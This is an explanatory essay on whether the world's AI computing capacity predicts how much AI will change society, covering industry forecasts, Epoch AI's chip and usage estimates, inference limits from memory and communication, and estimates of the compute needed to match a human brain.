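# Does total computing capacity predict how much AI changes society?

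## The claim that computing capacity shows how far AI will change society

In February 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, said at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. The fullest version of his statement, in The Tribune's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026), begins "If we are right" and ties the date to early versions of superintelligence. Outlook Business reported that by superintelligence he meant systems that could run a major company better than any executive or outdo top scientists at research. He acknowledged that the projections could be wrong but said they "bear serious consideration". Three weeks later he repeated the forecast in Washington, as Lichtenberg reported in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital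 balance* (2026).

Other people in the industry make similar comparisons. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, predicted at Davos in January 2026 that AI would be smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031, according to PPC Land (2026). Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that OpenAI has an AI workforce of ten million and that the leading laboratories' AI workforces are growing tenfold a year, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese report of his remarks, *OpenAI和Anthropic拥有的AI劳动力，将超过全人类*. At that rate, OpenAI's AI workforce would outnumber the world's eight billion people within three years.

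All of these forecasts compare a machine total with a human total, and the machine total depends largely on compute, the number of calculations per second that the available chips can perform. Whether compute predicts how much AI will change the way people work, earn and govern is a separate question.

### The unstated argument

Altman attached no unit to "intellectual capacity". To get from his sentence to a forecast about society, a listener has to make three assumptions. The first is that brains process information, so thinking is a kind of computing. The second is that machines also compute, so human and machine capacity can be measured on the same scale and totaled separately. The third is that whichever has the larger total does more of the world's thinking, and so has the larger effect on the world.

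Putting chips and brains on a single scale is unreliable because estimates of the compute that matches one human brain differ enormously. Even with a perfect conversion, inferring social change from total capacity would be doubtful. India has about four times as many people as the United States, and so roughly four times the total brain capacity, but a much smaller economy. Schooling, machinery, institutions and trade all affect how much people produce, and there is no obvious reason why they wouldn't also affect how much chips produce.

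Sam Altman compared the daily output of an AI company with that of all people in a December 2025 interview with Kantrowitz, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*. He measured both in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. *Sam Altman's Explanation*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quotes the passage: an AI company might generate 10 trillion tokens a day, while 8 billion people produce perhaps 20,000 each. The human total is 160 trillion, sixteen times the company's. OpenAI's compute has roughly tripled each year since 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. If one company's token output grew at that rate, it would match the human total in about two and a half years, in the middle of 2028. Altman called the comparison "really silly", though he thought it gave some idea of the magnitudes.

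The same arithmetic gives odd results for a single customer. Altman said in a livestream that OpenAI's heaviest user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month (Axios, *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*, 2026). That is 3.3 billion a day, or as many as about 167,000 people would produce at 20,000 each. The figure probably includes text that the models read, and Altman had warned that a fair comparison would count only what they write. But even if nine tokens in ten were reading, this customer would still match the output of almost 17,000 people, and it would be surprising if the customer got as much work done as they do.

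### Compute, training, inference and productivity

Computing capacity is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, performs about 10^15 of them per second at its peak in 16-bit arithmetic. Analysts often express the combined capacity of different chips as the number of H100s with the same total peak speed ("H100-equivalents").

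FLOP/s measures how fast a chip computes, and FLOP measures how many operations a job uses. People often confuse the two. The difference is like that between a power station's capacity in megawatts and the electricity it delivers over a year. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) relays New York Times figures for the number of operations used in training. OpenAI's GPT-1 took 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10^19) in 2018, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion (10^27) in 2026, about fifty million times as many. One H100 at full speed would need 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years, to train the newer model. A hundred thousand H100s would need 116 days, and longer in practice, since chips seldom run at their peak.

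Those numbers concern training, the phase that builds a model. Inference is when the finished model does work for somebody. In Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman compares training to the 22 years a person spends on an education and inference to the moment when that person answers a physics question. The distinction matters for forecasts because the two phases affect society at different times. A data centre that spends the spring training a model does no work for customers during those months, but from the summer on the model adds to what every data centre can do.

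The usual measure of economic effect is productivity, which has two versions. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of all inputs combined. Suppose a firm of 100 people buys AI services and then produces the same output with 80. Its labour productivity has risen by 25 per cent. If the AI services cost as much as 15 of the old salaries, and the firm has no other inputs, its total costs have fallen from 100 salaries to 95, and its TFP has risen by only about 5 per cent. Forecasters who predict a productivity boom often don't say which of the two they mean.

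### Three tests of a predictor

"Compute predicts effect" can mean that, over time, growth in compute predicts growth in effect. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, made the company's case for such a link in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), and the figures fit it closely. The table's last column divides revenue by capacity.

| Year | OpenAI's compute (gigawatts) | Revenue ($ billion) | Revenue per gigawatt ($ billion) |
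|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | more than 20 | more than 10.5 |

Friar believes that more compute would have brought even faster growth. The fit is striking, but it consists of three data points from one company. It also measures compute in electrical power, which understates the growth in calculations because newer chips do more with each watt. Revenue measures what customers paid, which may be far more or far less than what changed in their work. Altman told the Washington audience that OpenAI has to commit to infrastructure far in advance of revenue, so its compute partly reflects the sales it expects. Compute could therefore predict revenue without causing it, just as an airline's aircraft orders predict passenger numbers quite well if the airline forecasts demand correctly.

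MBI Deep Dives reports that customers of Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, sequenced more and more in 2023 and 2024. Yet Illumina's core revenue slipped because the price of sequencing fell faster than the volume rose. A stricter version of the test over time would therefore be to check whether an unexpected surge or pause in compute comes before a change in effect, and by how long.

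Comparing places to see whether those with more compute change more avoids the problem that almost everything in AI has risen at once. But a place's compute can't be judged by the data centres located there. Abilene, Texas, hosts OpenAI's flagship data centre, and nobody expects its law firms to change faster than London's as a result. In New Delhi, Altman said India had more than a hundred million weekly ChatGPT users, and the chips that serve them need not be in India. He also thought Indian companies were slightly ahead of American ones in adopting AI, or moving faster, though this is a seller's impression and not a measurement. The sensible comparison is between the amounts of compute that people in each place use, wherever the chips are, but that already measures use rather than capacity.

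The hardest test of this claim is whether compute improves a forecast once we know how capable the models are and how much people use them. Suppose firms in two countries run the same models on the same tasks for the same number of hours. Learning that one country owns twice the compute probably shouldn't change a forecast of this year's productivity, but it could well change next year's. Spare capacity leaves room for more use, and Altman says OpenAI is always short of compute, so it either turns customers away or the price rises. Extra compute can also go into training better models.

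So compute may add nothing to what measures of AI's ability and use already show about the present, yet still help predict the future. This could be true even if compute is the root cause. Rain in the hills causes the flood in the town, but anyone who can read the town's river gauge learns nothing more about today's water level from the rain. The rain still helps predict tomorrow's level. Compute is useful to forecasters in the same way, since companies order chips and power years before anyone can measure the ability or use that will follow.

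### Economic and strategic effect

AI's effect on society can be economic, meaning changes in output, productivity and jobs, or strategic, meaning changes in the power that countries and companies have over one another. Everyone can gain economically at the same time, but power is relative, so strategic effect depends more on shares of compute than on the total. If every country tripled its compute, output might rise everywhere while the balance of power stayed the same.

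Altman draws both kinds from the same forecast. On the economic side, he expects that people will find it "very hard to outwork a GPU" (a graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most AI) and that this will upset the balance between labour and capital. He also told the Washington audience that he could imagine quality of life rising for years while gross domestic product, as statisticians now measure it, fell along with prices. He may be right, but this makes the forecast harder to refute, and a forecaster would do well to choose how to measure the effect before looking at any results.

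Altman warned in New Delhi that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026) reports that he also worried about data and compute being concentrated in a few hands. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports the most extreme version, an outcome he described to OpenAI's staff in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs". But when his interviewer in Washington asked where the United States was most vulnerable, he named the supply chain for infrastructure, slow adoption at home, and the chance that the rest of the world would not build on American technology. Of these, only the supply chain directly affects how much compute the country has.

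### From capacity to effect

Between a stock of chips and a change in society lie several quantities, and one can write the effect as their product:

effect = capacity that exists × share in use × ability per unit × share of that ability that reaches tasks AI can and may do × value of those tasks while the others stay fixed

Announced computing capacity can far exceed what exists. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. That September, plans for Stargate, its data-centre building programme, stood at nearly 7 gigawatts, and Fortune (2026) lists later additions of more than 1 gigawatt in Michigan, 3.2 in Georgia and about 8 in Ohio. These plans total about 19 gigawatts, ten times OpenAI's 2025 capacity, but the total combines power contracts with computing capacity.

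The share of computing capacity in use falls when chips sit idle or fail. Bad weather, for example, temporarily shut down the Abilene site. Of the chips that are running, only those used for inference do work for customers.

Ability per unit, meaning how much a given amount of compute accomplishes, changes quickly. Altman said the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem fell about a thousandfold between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and GPT-5.4. He recalled the gap between the two as about sixteen months but wasn't sure.

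Even when a model can do a task, the law, a client or a cautious manager may not allow it, or the model may lack the firm's data. Friar said OpenAI's priority for 2026 was closing the gap between what AI makes possible and how people use it, which suggests that the company does not see compute as its only constraint.

The value of a task depends on everything around it. The Core's *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026) reports an example that Vishal Sikka, the founder of the software company Vianai, gave at the New Delhi summit. One developer rebuilt a large public service in 14 days, a job that had once taken a team of 15 nine months. That is a nearly 300-fold saving in labour. How much the public gained depends on whether software had been holding the service back, because output is limited by its weak links, the tasks that abundant work elsewhere cannot replace.

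Because the quantities multiply, compute predicts AI's effect on society only if the others hold steady or move with it. Suppose compute triples in a year. If nothing else changes, the effect triples. If ability per unit of compute also doubles, AI could do six times as much work. But if the tasks open to AI grow by only a fifth, they limit the growth in the effect to 20 per cent.

OpenAI's revenue held steady at $10 billion per gigawatt while the cost of producing a given hard answer fell sharply over roughly the same period. Either the price of each answer fell about as fast, or customers moved on to jobs that needed more computing, which used up the savings. Probably both happened. Revenue tracked computing capacity because these large changes happened to offset each other, and they may not continue to do so.

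Forecasts based on computing capacity alone can also underestimate change. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said at the same summit that even if the technology stopped improving, its economic impact could still become much greater, because firms take time to adopt it. If he is right, a year with no new chips could still bring a large change.

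## Counting the computing capacity that exists and is in use

No company or government publishes a figure for how much computing capacity exists. Chip makers report their revenue but seldom how many chips they sold, and few AI companies disclose what they run. Most of the figures in this section therefore rest on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, money and data behind AI. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold capacity equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

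### From company accounts to a world total

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, calculates its total by adding up estimates for each chip model in each quarter. For Nvidia and AMD, the researchers start from the revenue in the companies' accounts, split it among chip models using analysts' estimates and press reports, then divide each part by the chip's price. For the last quarter of 2024, for example, Epoch AI lists about 681,000 H100s and closely related H200s at $25,000 each, or $17 billion in all. Google designs its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and obtains them through the chip company Broadcom, so the TPU estimates draw on Broadcom's accounts. The researchers are least sure about Amazon's Trainium chips, because their evidence for these is mostly indirect. Most of the researchers' ranges span about a factor of two.

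To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. One seventh-generation TPU counts as 2.3 H100s, and one older v5e TPU as 0.2. A plain count of chips can therefore be misleading. In the first quarter of 2024, Google received about 416,000 v5e chips and Nvidia sold about 551,000 H100s and H200s, but the Google chips came to only 83,000 H100-equivalents.

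Measuring in 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic rarely changes the ratio between two chips, but it does change the total in FLOP/s. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and half as many in 16-bit, so twenty million H100e is about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 8-bit and 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 16-bit. Comparisons between this total and another quantity are valid only if both use the same precision.

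Electricity provides a rough check on how many chips are running. An earlier count of a little over 15 million H100e, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, implied that the chips alone would draw more than 10 gigawatts at their rated power. Servers, networks and cooling roughly double the power a site needs, so running all those chips would take about 20 gigawatts of data centres. Anyone claiming that many more chips were running would have to explain where the power came from.

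### Sold chips and running chips

A chip counts as sold when its maker books the revenue, which can be months before anyone uses it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. Nvidia may also book a sale when its chips reach a server builder, before any data centre has them.

Nobody knows how long chips take on average to start work after they are sold, so Epoch AI calculates two cases. With a delay of one quarter, the capacity running at the end of 2025 equals everything sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. With a delay of two quarters, it equals everything sold by the end of June, or about 12 million.

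The delay hides so much capacity because the total is growing fast. When a total triples every year, a three-month delay hides 24 per cent of it and a six-month delay hides 42 per cent. In a market growing by 5 per cent a year, a three-month delay would hide about 1 per cent.

### Stock and flow

The stock of compute is everything that exists at one moment, and the flow is what chip makers add during a period. Reports often give a growth rate without saying which one it describes, and the two rates can differ a good deal. The stock roughly tripled in 2025. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute chip makers sell each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

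The table below shows how these fit together. It works backwards from Epoch AI's figures for 2025, which put the stock at 20 million H100e, triple the level a year earlier, and additions at 2.7 times those of 2024. The last two rows are a projection that assumes additions keep growing 2.5-fold each year.

| Year | Added during the year (million H100e) | Stock at year end (million H100e) | Growth of additions | Growth of stock |
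|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 1.7 | – | – |
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | – | 3.9× |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 2.7× | 3.0× |
| 2026 (projected) | 33 | 53 | 2.5× | 2.7× |
| 2027 (projected) | 83 | 137 | 2.5× | 2.6× |

As a check, Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.7 million in the first row.

Total capacity grew faster than quarterly additions because of a surge in 2023. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, quarterly additions grew about sixfold in a year, which added many new chips to a small existing stock. When growth in additions slows, growth in total capacity slows too, but it takes a few years to catch up. Epoch AI's figure of 3.3 times a year for growth in total capacity since 2022 also reflects this surge.

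Two-thirds of the compute sold by the end of 2025 was less than a year old, so retired chips hardly affect the total. If chip makers had sold as much in 2026 as in 2025, the total would still have grown by two-thirds. The world's capacity for AI work can therefore increase rapidly even when chip sales slow.

It is unclear whether sales are slowing. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. The computing capacity of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. That is more than the whole world's stock at the end of 2023. The number of chips rose by only about 65 per cent, to roughly 800,000, and the rest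 of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

Sales figures can't show who uses the chips. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years. Friar gave that capacity in gigawatts alongside the company's revenue, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the figures into numbers of chips.

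The researchers first had to decide whether OpenAI's gigawatt figure covered only its computing equipment or whole sites including cooling, which can draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power. They thought it 90 per cent likely that the figure covered only the equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million H100s. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts per chip but has 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so the same power could run GB200s equivalent to 2.3 million H100s.

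OpenAI uses a mix of chips, so to estimate its capacity from power, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling shortly before. This gives 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and dividing its rate of spending at the end of the year by the rental price of an H100 gives 1.64 million. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

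The close fit between compute and revenue in Friar's figures depends on measuring compute in electrical power. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold, but its compute measured in H100e grew 17-fold. Revenue per gigawatt held steady, while revenue per H100e fell from about $19,000 to about $11,500.

### Who uses the capacity

Most owners of AI chips are not the best-known AI developers. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies like these. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five leading developers were using, wherever the chips were. The last column compares each estimate with a running stock of 16 million H100e.

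| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% range | Share of running stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 | – | 38% |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five together probably had less than half of the world's running compute. That is consistent with chips taking one quarter to install. If they take two quarters and only 12 million H100e were running, the five had about half.

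Nobody has a full breakdown of the rest. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta divided its chips about evenly between advanced AI and the recommendation systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Google says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. Other likely users are smaller developers of language models, firms that run models anyone can download, and systems for video, biology and robotics. All these chips may well affect society, but people who talk about machines out-thinking humanity probably don't mean recommendation systems.

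About half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to inference and the rest to research and development, which includes training. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development. Half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e is 870,000, or about 5 per cent of the world's running stock. With around a billion users, OpenAI had one H100e for inference per 1,150 users.

These shares have probably shifted in 2026. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling every year. Epoch AI considers a case in which the two companies start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 per cent within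 five. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the world's. To keep it quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, from a level already close to $1 trillion. A forecast that extends the leading developers' recent growth therefore has to include either a much larger chip industry or a date when growth slows.

### Memory and communication between chips

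Peak FLOP/s measures how fast a chip can calculate when the data is already in place. Moving the data into place often takes longer than the calculation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out an example with Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable language model with a trillion weights (the numbers set during training), running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips.

When a user sends a prompt, the rack processes all of its tokens at once, and the speed of calculation limits how quickly it finishes. A prompt of 8,000 tokens takes about one thousandth of a second. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the rack has to fetch all 500 gigabytes of weights from memory. Even at 576 terabytes per second, each fetch takes almost as long as processing the whole prompt, so an answer of 1,000 tokens needs about 0.87 seconds of fetching. With a single user, the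 parts of the chips that do arithmetic would be unused for almost all of that time.

Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that one fetch produces a token for each of them. In this example, calculation speed becomes the limit only when about 870 people share the rack.

Long conversations also need memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read. These take up about 280 megabytes per user for a prompt of 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes for one of 128,000. AI agents often have prompts of the latter length because they carry out long tasks and keep a record of their work. SemiAnalysis found that long conversations strain the chips' fastest memory and make operators move some of these results to slower memory.

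Communication between chips adds a further delay. Each GB200 chip has about 186 gigabytes of its fastest memory, so the 500 gigabytes of weights have to be spread over several chips. These chips exchange partial results for every token, and a chip can't run at its peak speed while it waits for another.

Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 real test runs of a closely related model. They fit best when it assumed that chips reach 65 per cent of their peak calculating speed and 30 per cent of their peak memory speed. The memory figure also covers time lost in communication between chips. With those corrections, the GB200 and similar GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40 per cent of the world's compute, could generate 20 billion tokens a second in reply to prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million in reply to prompts of 128,000 tokens.

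Altman estimates that humanity produces 160 trillion tokens a day, or about 1.9 billion a second. By the end of 2025, these chips could have produced about ten times as many tokens as humanity or about a quarter as many, depending only on the length of the prompts.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, applied the index to chip sales and found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A forecaster who thinks a milestone requires a hundredfold increase in capacity would predict it in 4.8 years at the slower rate and 3 years at the faster one. However, one year's growth is weak evidence of a trend, and plain FLOP/s is still the better guide for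 work limited by calculation speed, such as reading short prompts.

### Errors to look for in capacity figures

A world total of 20 million H100e overstates the computing capacity running advanced AI, because some of the chips sold are not running, some are used for other work, and chips run below their peak speed. The next table corrects for all three, using figures for the end of 2025.

| Step | Multiply by | Million H100e left |
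|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | – | 20 |
| Chips running, with a one-quarter delay | 0.8 | 16 |
| Chips that the five leading developers use | 0.38 | 6.1 |
| Chips that serve users, if all five split their compute as OpenAI does | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Speed in practice, at 65 per cent of peak | 0.65 | 2.0 |

The result is a tenth of the headline figure. It is probably too low as an estimate of all advanced AI at work, since other companies also run capable models. Microsoft's copies of OpenAI's models, for example, might add as much as a quarter to OpenAI's total. The 65 per cent figure comes from one family of models on Nvidia chips, and work that depends on memory would run further below peak. An estimate of how much AI could be at work in an emergency would leave out the fourth step, because developers can switch research chips to serving users.

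Double counting inflates totals. Anthropic rents chips from Google, so adding the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owns to the 1.2 million that Anthropic uses counts some of them twice. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent a data centre of about 300,000 H100e from SpaceXAI, and this capacity belongs under SpaceXAI in a list of owners but under Anthropic in a list of users.

Overstating or understating total compute by the same factor every year doesn't affect the growth rate, but it shifts the date at which the total appears to cross a threshold. With compute tripling each year, a tenfold overstatement makes the crossing appear about two years too early.

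## Converting computing capacity into human brains

The number of brain-equivalents in a stock of compute is its total FLOP/s divided by the FLOP/s needed to match one human brain. Forecasters have made such comparisons for decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both plotted the rising speed of computers to estimate when it would match the brain's. Altman's forecast for 2028 makes a similar comparison with all human brains combined. Estimates of the world's stock of AI chips are uncertain by a factor of about two, but estimates for the brain differ by many factors of ten, so the result depends mostly on which brain estimate is used.

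### What it means to match a brain

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can perform, given the right software. This differs from asking how many FLOP/s the brain performs, since neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic.

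Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* compares matching a brain with a computer to matching a steel bridge with a brick one. A builder can work out how many bricks would do the steel's job, but that number isn't a property of the steel bridge, and a better design might need fewer. Similarly, 10^15 FLOP/s could be enough to match a brain even if a better program needed only a hundredth of that.

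The figure covers the compute for running a trained system, including learning new tasks as people do. It excludes the compute used to train the system and assumes enough memory to keep the processors busy.

### Four ways to estimate the brain figure

The mechanistic method, to which Carlsmith gives the most weight, estimates the figure from the brain's parts. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send one another electrical pulses, or spikes, across junctions called synapses. Processes inside a neuron can affect behaviour only through the signals it sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry.

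Joseph Carlsmith estimates that a brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. Modelling the effect of each arrival takes 1 FLOP in a simple model, or up to 100 to allow for complications, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Working out when each of the 10^11 neurons fires takes another 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range. The million corresponds roughly to using the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the electrical currents in a nerve cell, and he expects many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail unnecessary. He thinks learning and the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, probably won't add much.

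The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 100 spikes a second in 1998 and Kurzweil assumed 200 in 1999, at least a hundred times the rate above. The estimate depends even more on how much detail the simulation includes. A deep neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues built in 2020 to imitate a single neuron would imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and Anders Sandberg and Bostrom put a simulation of individual molecules at 10^43 FLOP/s. Less computation may be enough, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so a simulation may not need to model every one. Neuroscientists can't yet tell which details are needed, because they have no reliable way to measure how a neuron turns its inputs into an output during live behaviour, and they don't know what most circuits do.

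The functional method takes the computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye. He assumed that it detects edges and motion, which takes 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is 1,000 to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives an estimate of 10^12 to 10^15. But the retina also does other things, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changing light. Newer neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

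Another estimate starts from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, takes about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that pace takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, Carlsmith guessed how much of the visual cortex does the same job and how much more compute the network would need to equal human vision. He calls these guesses "very made-up". If a tenth of the visual cortex does the job and the network needs ten times more compute, the whole brain comes to between 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s. If only a hundredth of the primary visual cortex does it and the network needs a thousand times more compute, the estimate rises to between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

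The limit method uses physical limits to bound the computing capacity needed to match the brain. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, a minimum set by Landauer's principle. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Ordinary chips erase bits whenever they calculate, so even an ideal computer running on 20 watts could not exceed about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^21 in 8-bit arithmetic. This is not a strict upper bound for the brain, which need not compute the way chips do. Several of the experts were nonetheless confident that the true requirement is far lower.

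The communication method estimates the brain's computing capacity from how fast information moves around it. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain moves information no faster than Nvidia's V100, an older chip that reaches about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the brain's computing capacity may also be no greater than the chip's.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
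|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes arriving at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Retina, as a detector of edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Retina, as modelled by neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Visual cortex, compared with an image classifier | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Energy needed to erase bits | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Comparison with a V100 chip | 10^14 or less |

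Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. The range from 10^13 to 10^17 comes only from the mechanistic method, and his own uncertainty extends well above it. He found the arguments for smaller figures more convincing than those for larger ones. He noted that it is generally easier to show that a given capacity is enough than that it is necessary.

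### From a few hundred minds to 20 million

In early 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the timing of advanced AI, counted the world's brain-equivalents in *Global computing capacity*, which covers all computers. The researchers divided yearly hardware spending of $300 billion to $1,500 billion by the lowest price of computing, about $3 per billion FLOP/s, and assumed that machines last three years. After adjusting the lower end to fit an inventory for 2007, they estimated total capacity at 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

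The brain estimates used here range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. At the median, all the world's computers could have run 200 to 1,500 extra minds. With the highest estimate of computing capacity and the lowest brain estimate, they could have run about 50 million, less than 1 per cent of the world's population. With the lowest capacity estimate and the highest brain estimate, they could not have matched a thousandth of one brain. The brain estimates differ by a factor of 300 billion, compared with 7.5 for the capacity estimates.

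AI Impacts has since marked that page as out of date. Its *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimates that graphics chips and Google's TPUs alone provide about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or the computing capacity of 4,000 human brains by the old median estimate.

The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 can perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that equals 20 million brains, or 0.24 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion. Parity with all human brains would take 415 times as much compute. The number of years until then is the logarithm of 415 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, which gives 5.5 years if the stock triples every year.

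| FLOP/s per brain | Origin of the figure | Brains matched, end of 2025 | Years to parity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 2 billion | 1.3 | Spring 2027 |
| 3 × 10^13 | Lowest estimate in AI Impacts' range | 670 million | 2.3 | Spring 2028 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure | 20 million | 5.5 | Mid-2031 |
| 10^17 | Top of his mechanistic range | 200,000 | 9.7 | Autumn 2035 |
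| 10^18 | AI Impacts' median | 20,000 | 11.8 | Autumn 2037 |

Changing the brain figure by a factor of ten moves the date by 2.1 years. The growth rate matters less over this period. The central case takes 5.0 years if the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, its average pace since 2022, and 6.3 years if it grows 2.6-fold. Counting in 8-bit arithmetic doubles the chips' FLOP/s and makes every date in the table about seven months earlier.

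The later dates also assume that the industry can keep tripling its stock. At 10^15 per brain, parity takes 8.3 billion H100e, one for every person alive. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that data centres would need 550 watts per H100e in 2027, down from 1,300 in 2023. At 550 watts each, 8.3 billion H100e would draw about 4.6 terawatts, more than three times US generating capacity. If the power per H100e kept falling at the same pace until 2031, they would still draw about 1.9 terawatts. At 10^13 per brain, parity takes only 83 million H100e, which would draw about 46 gigawatts at 550 watts each.

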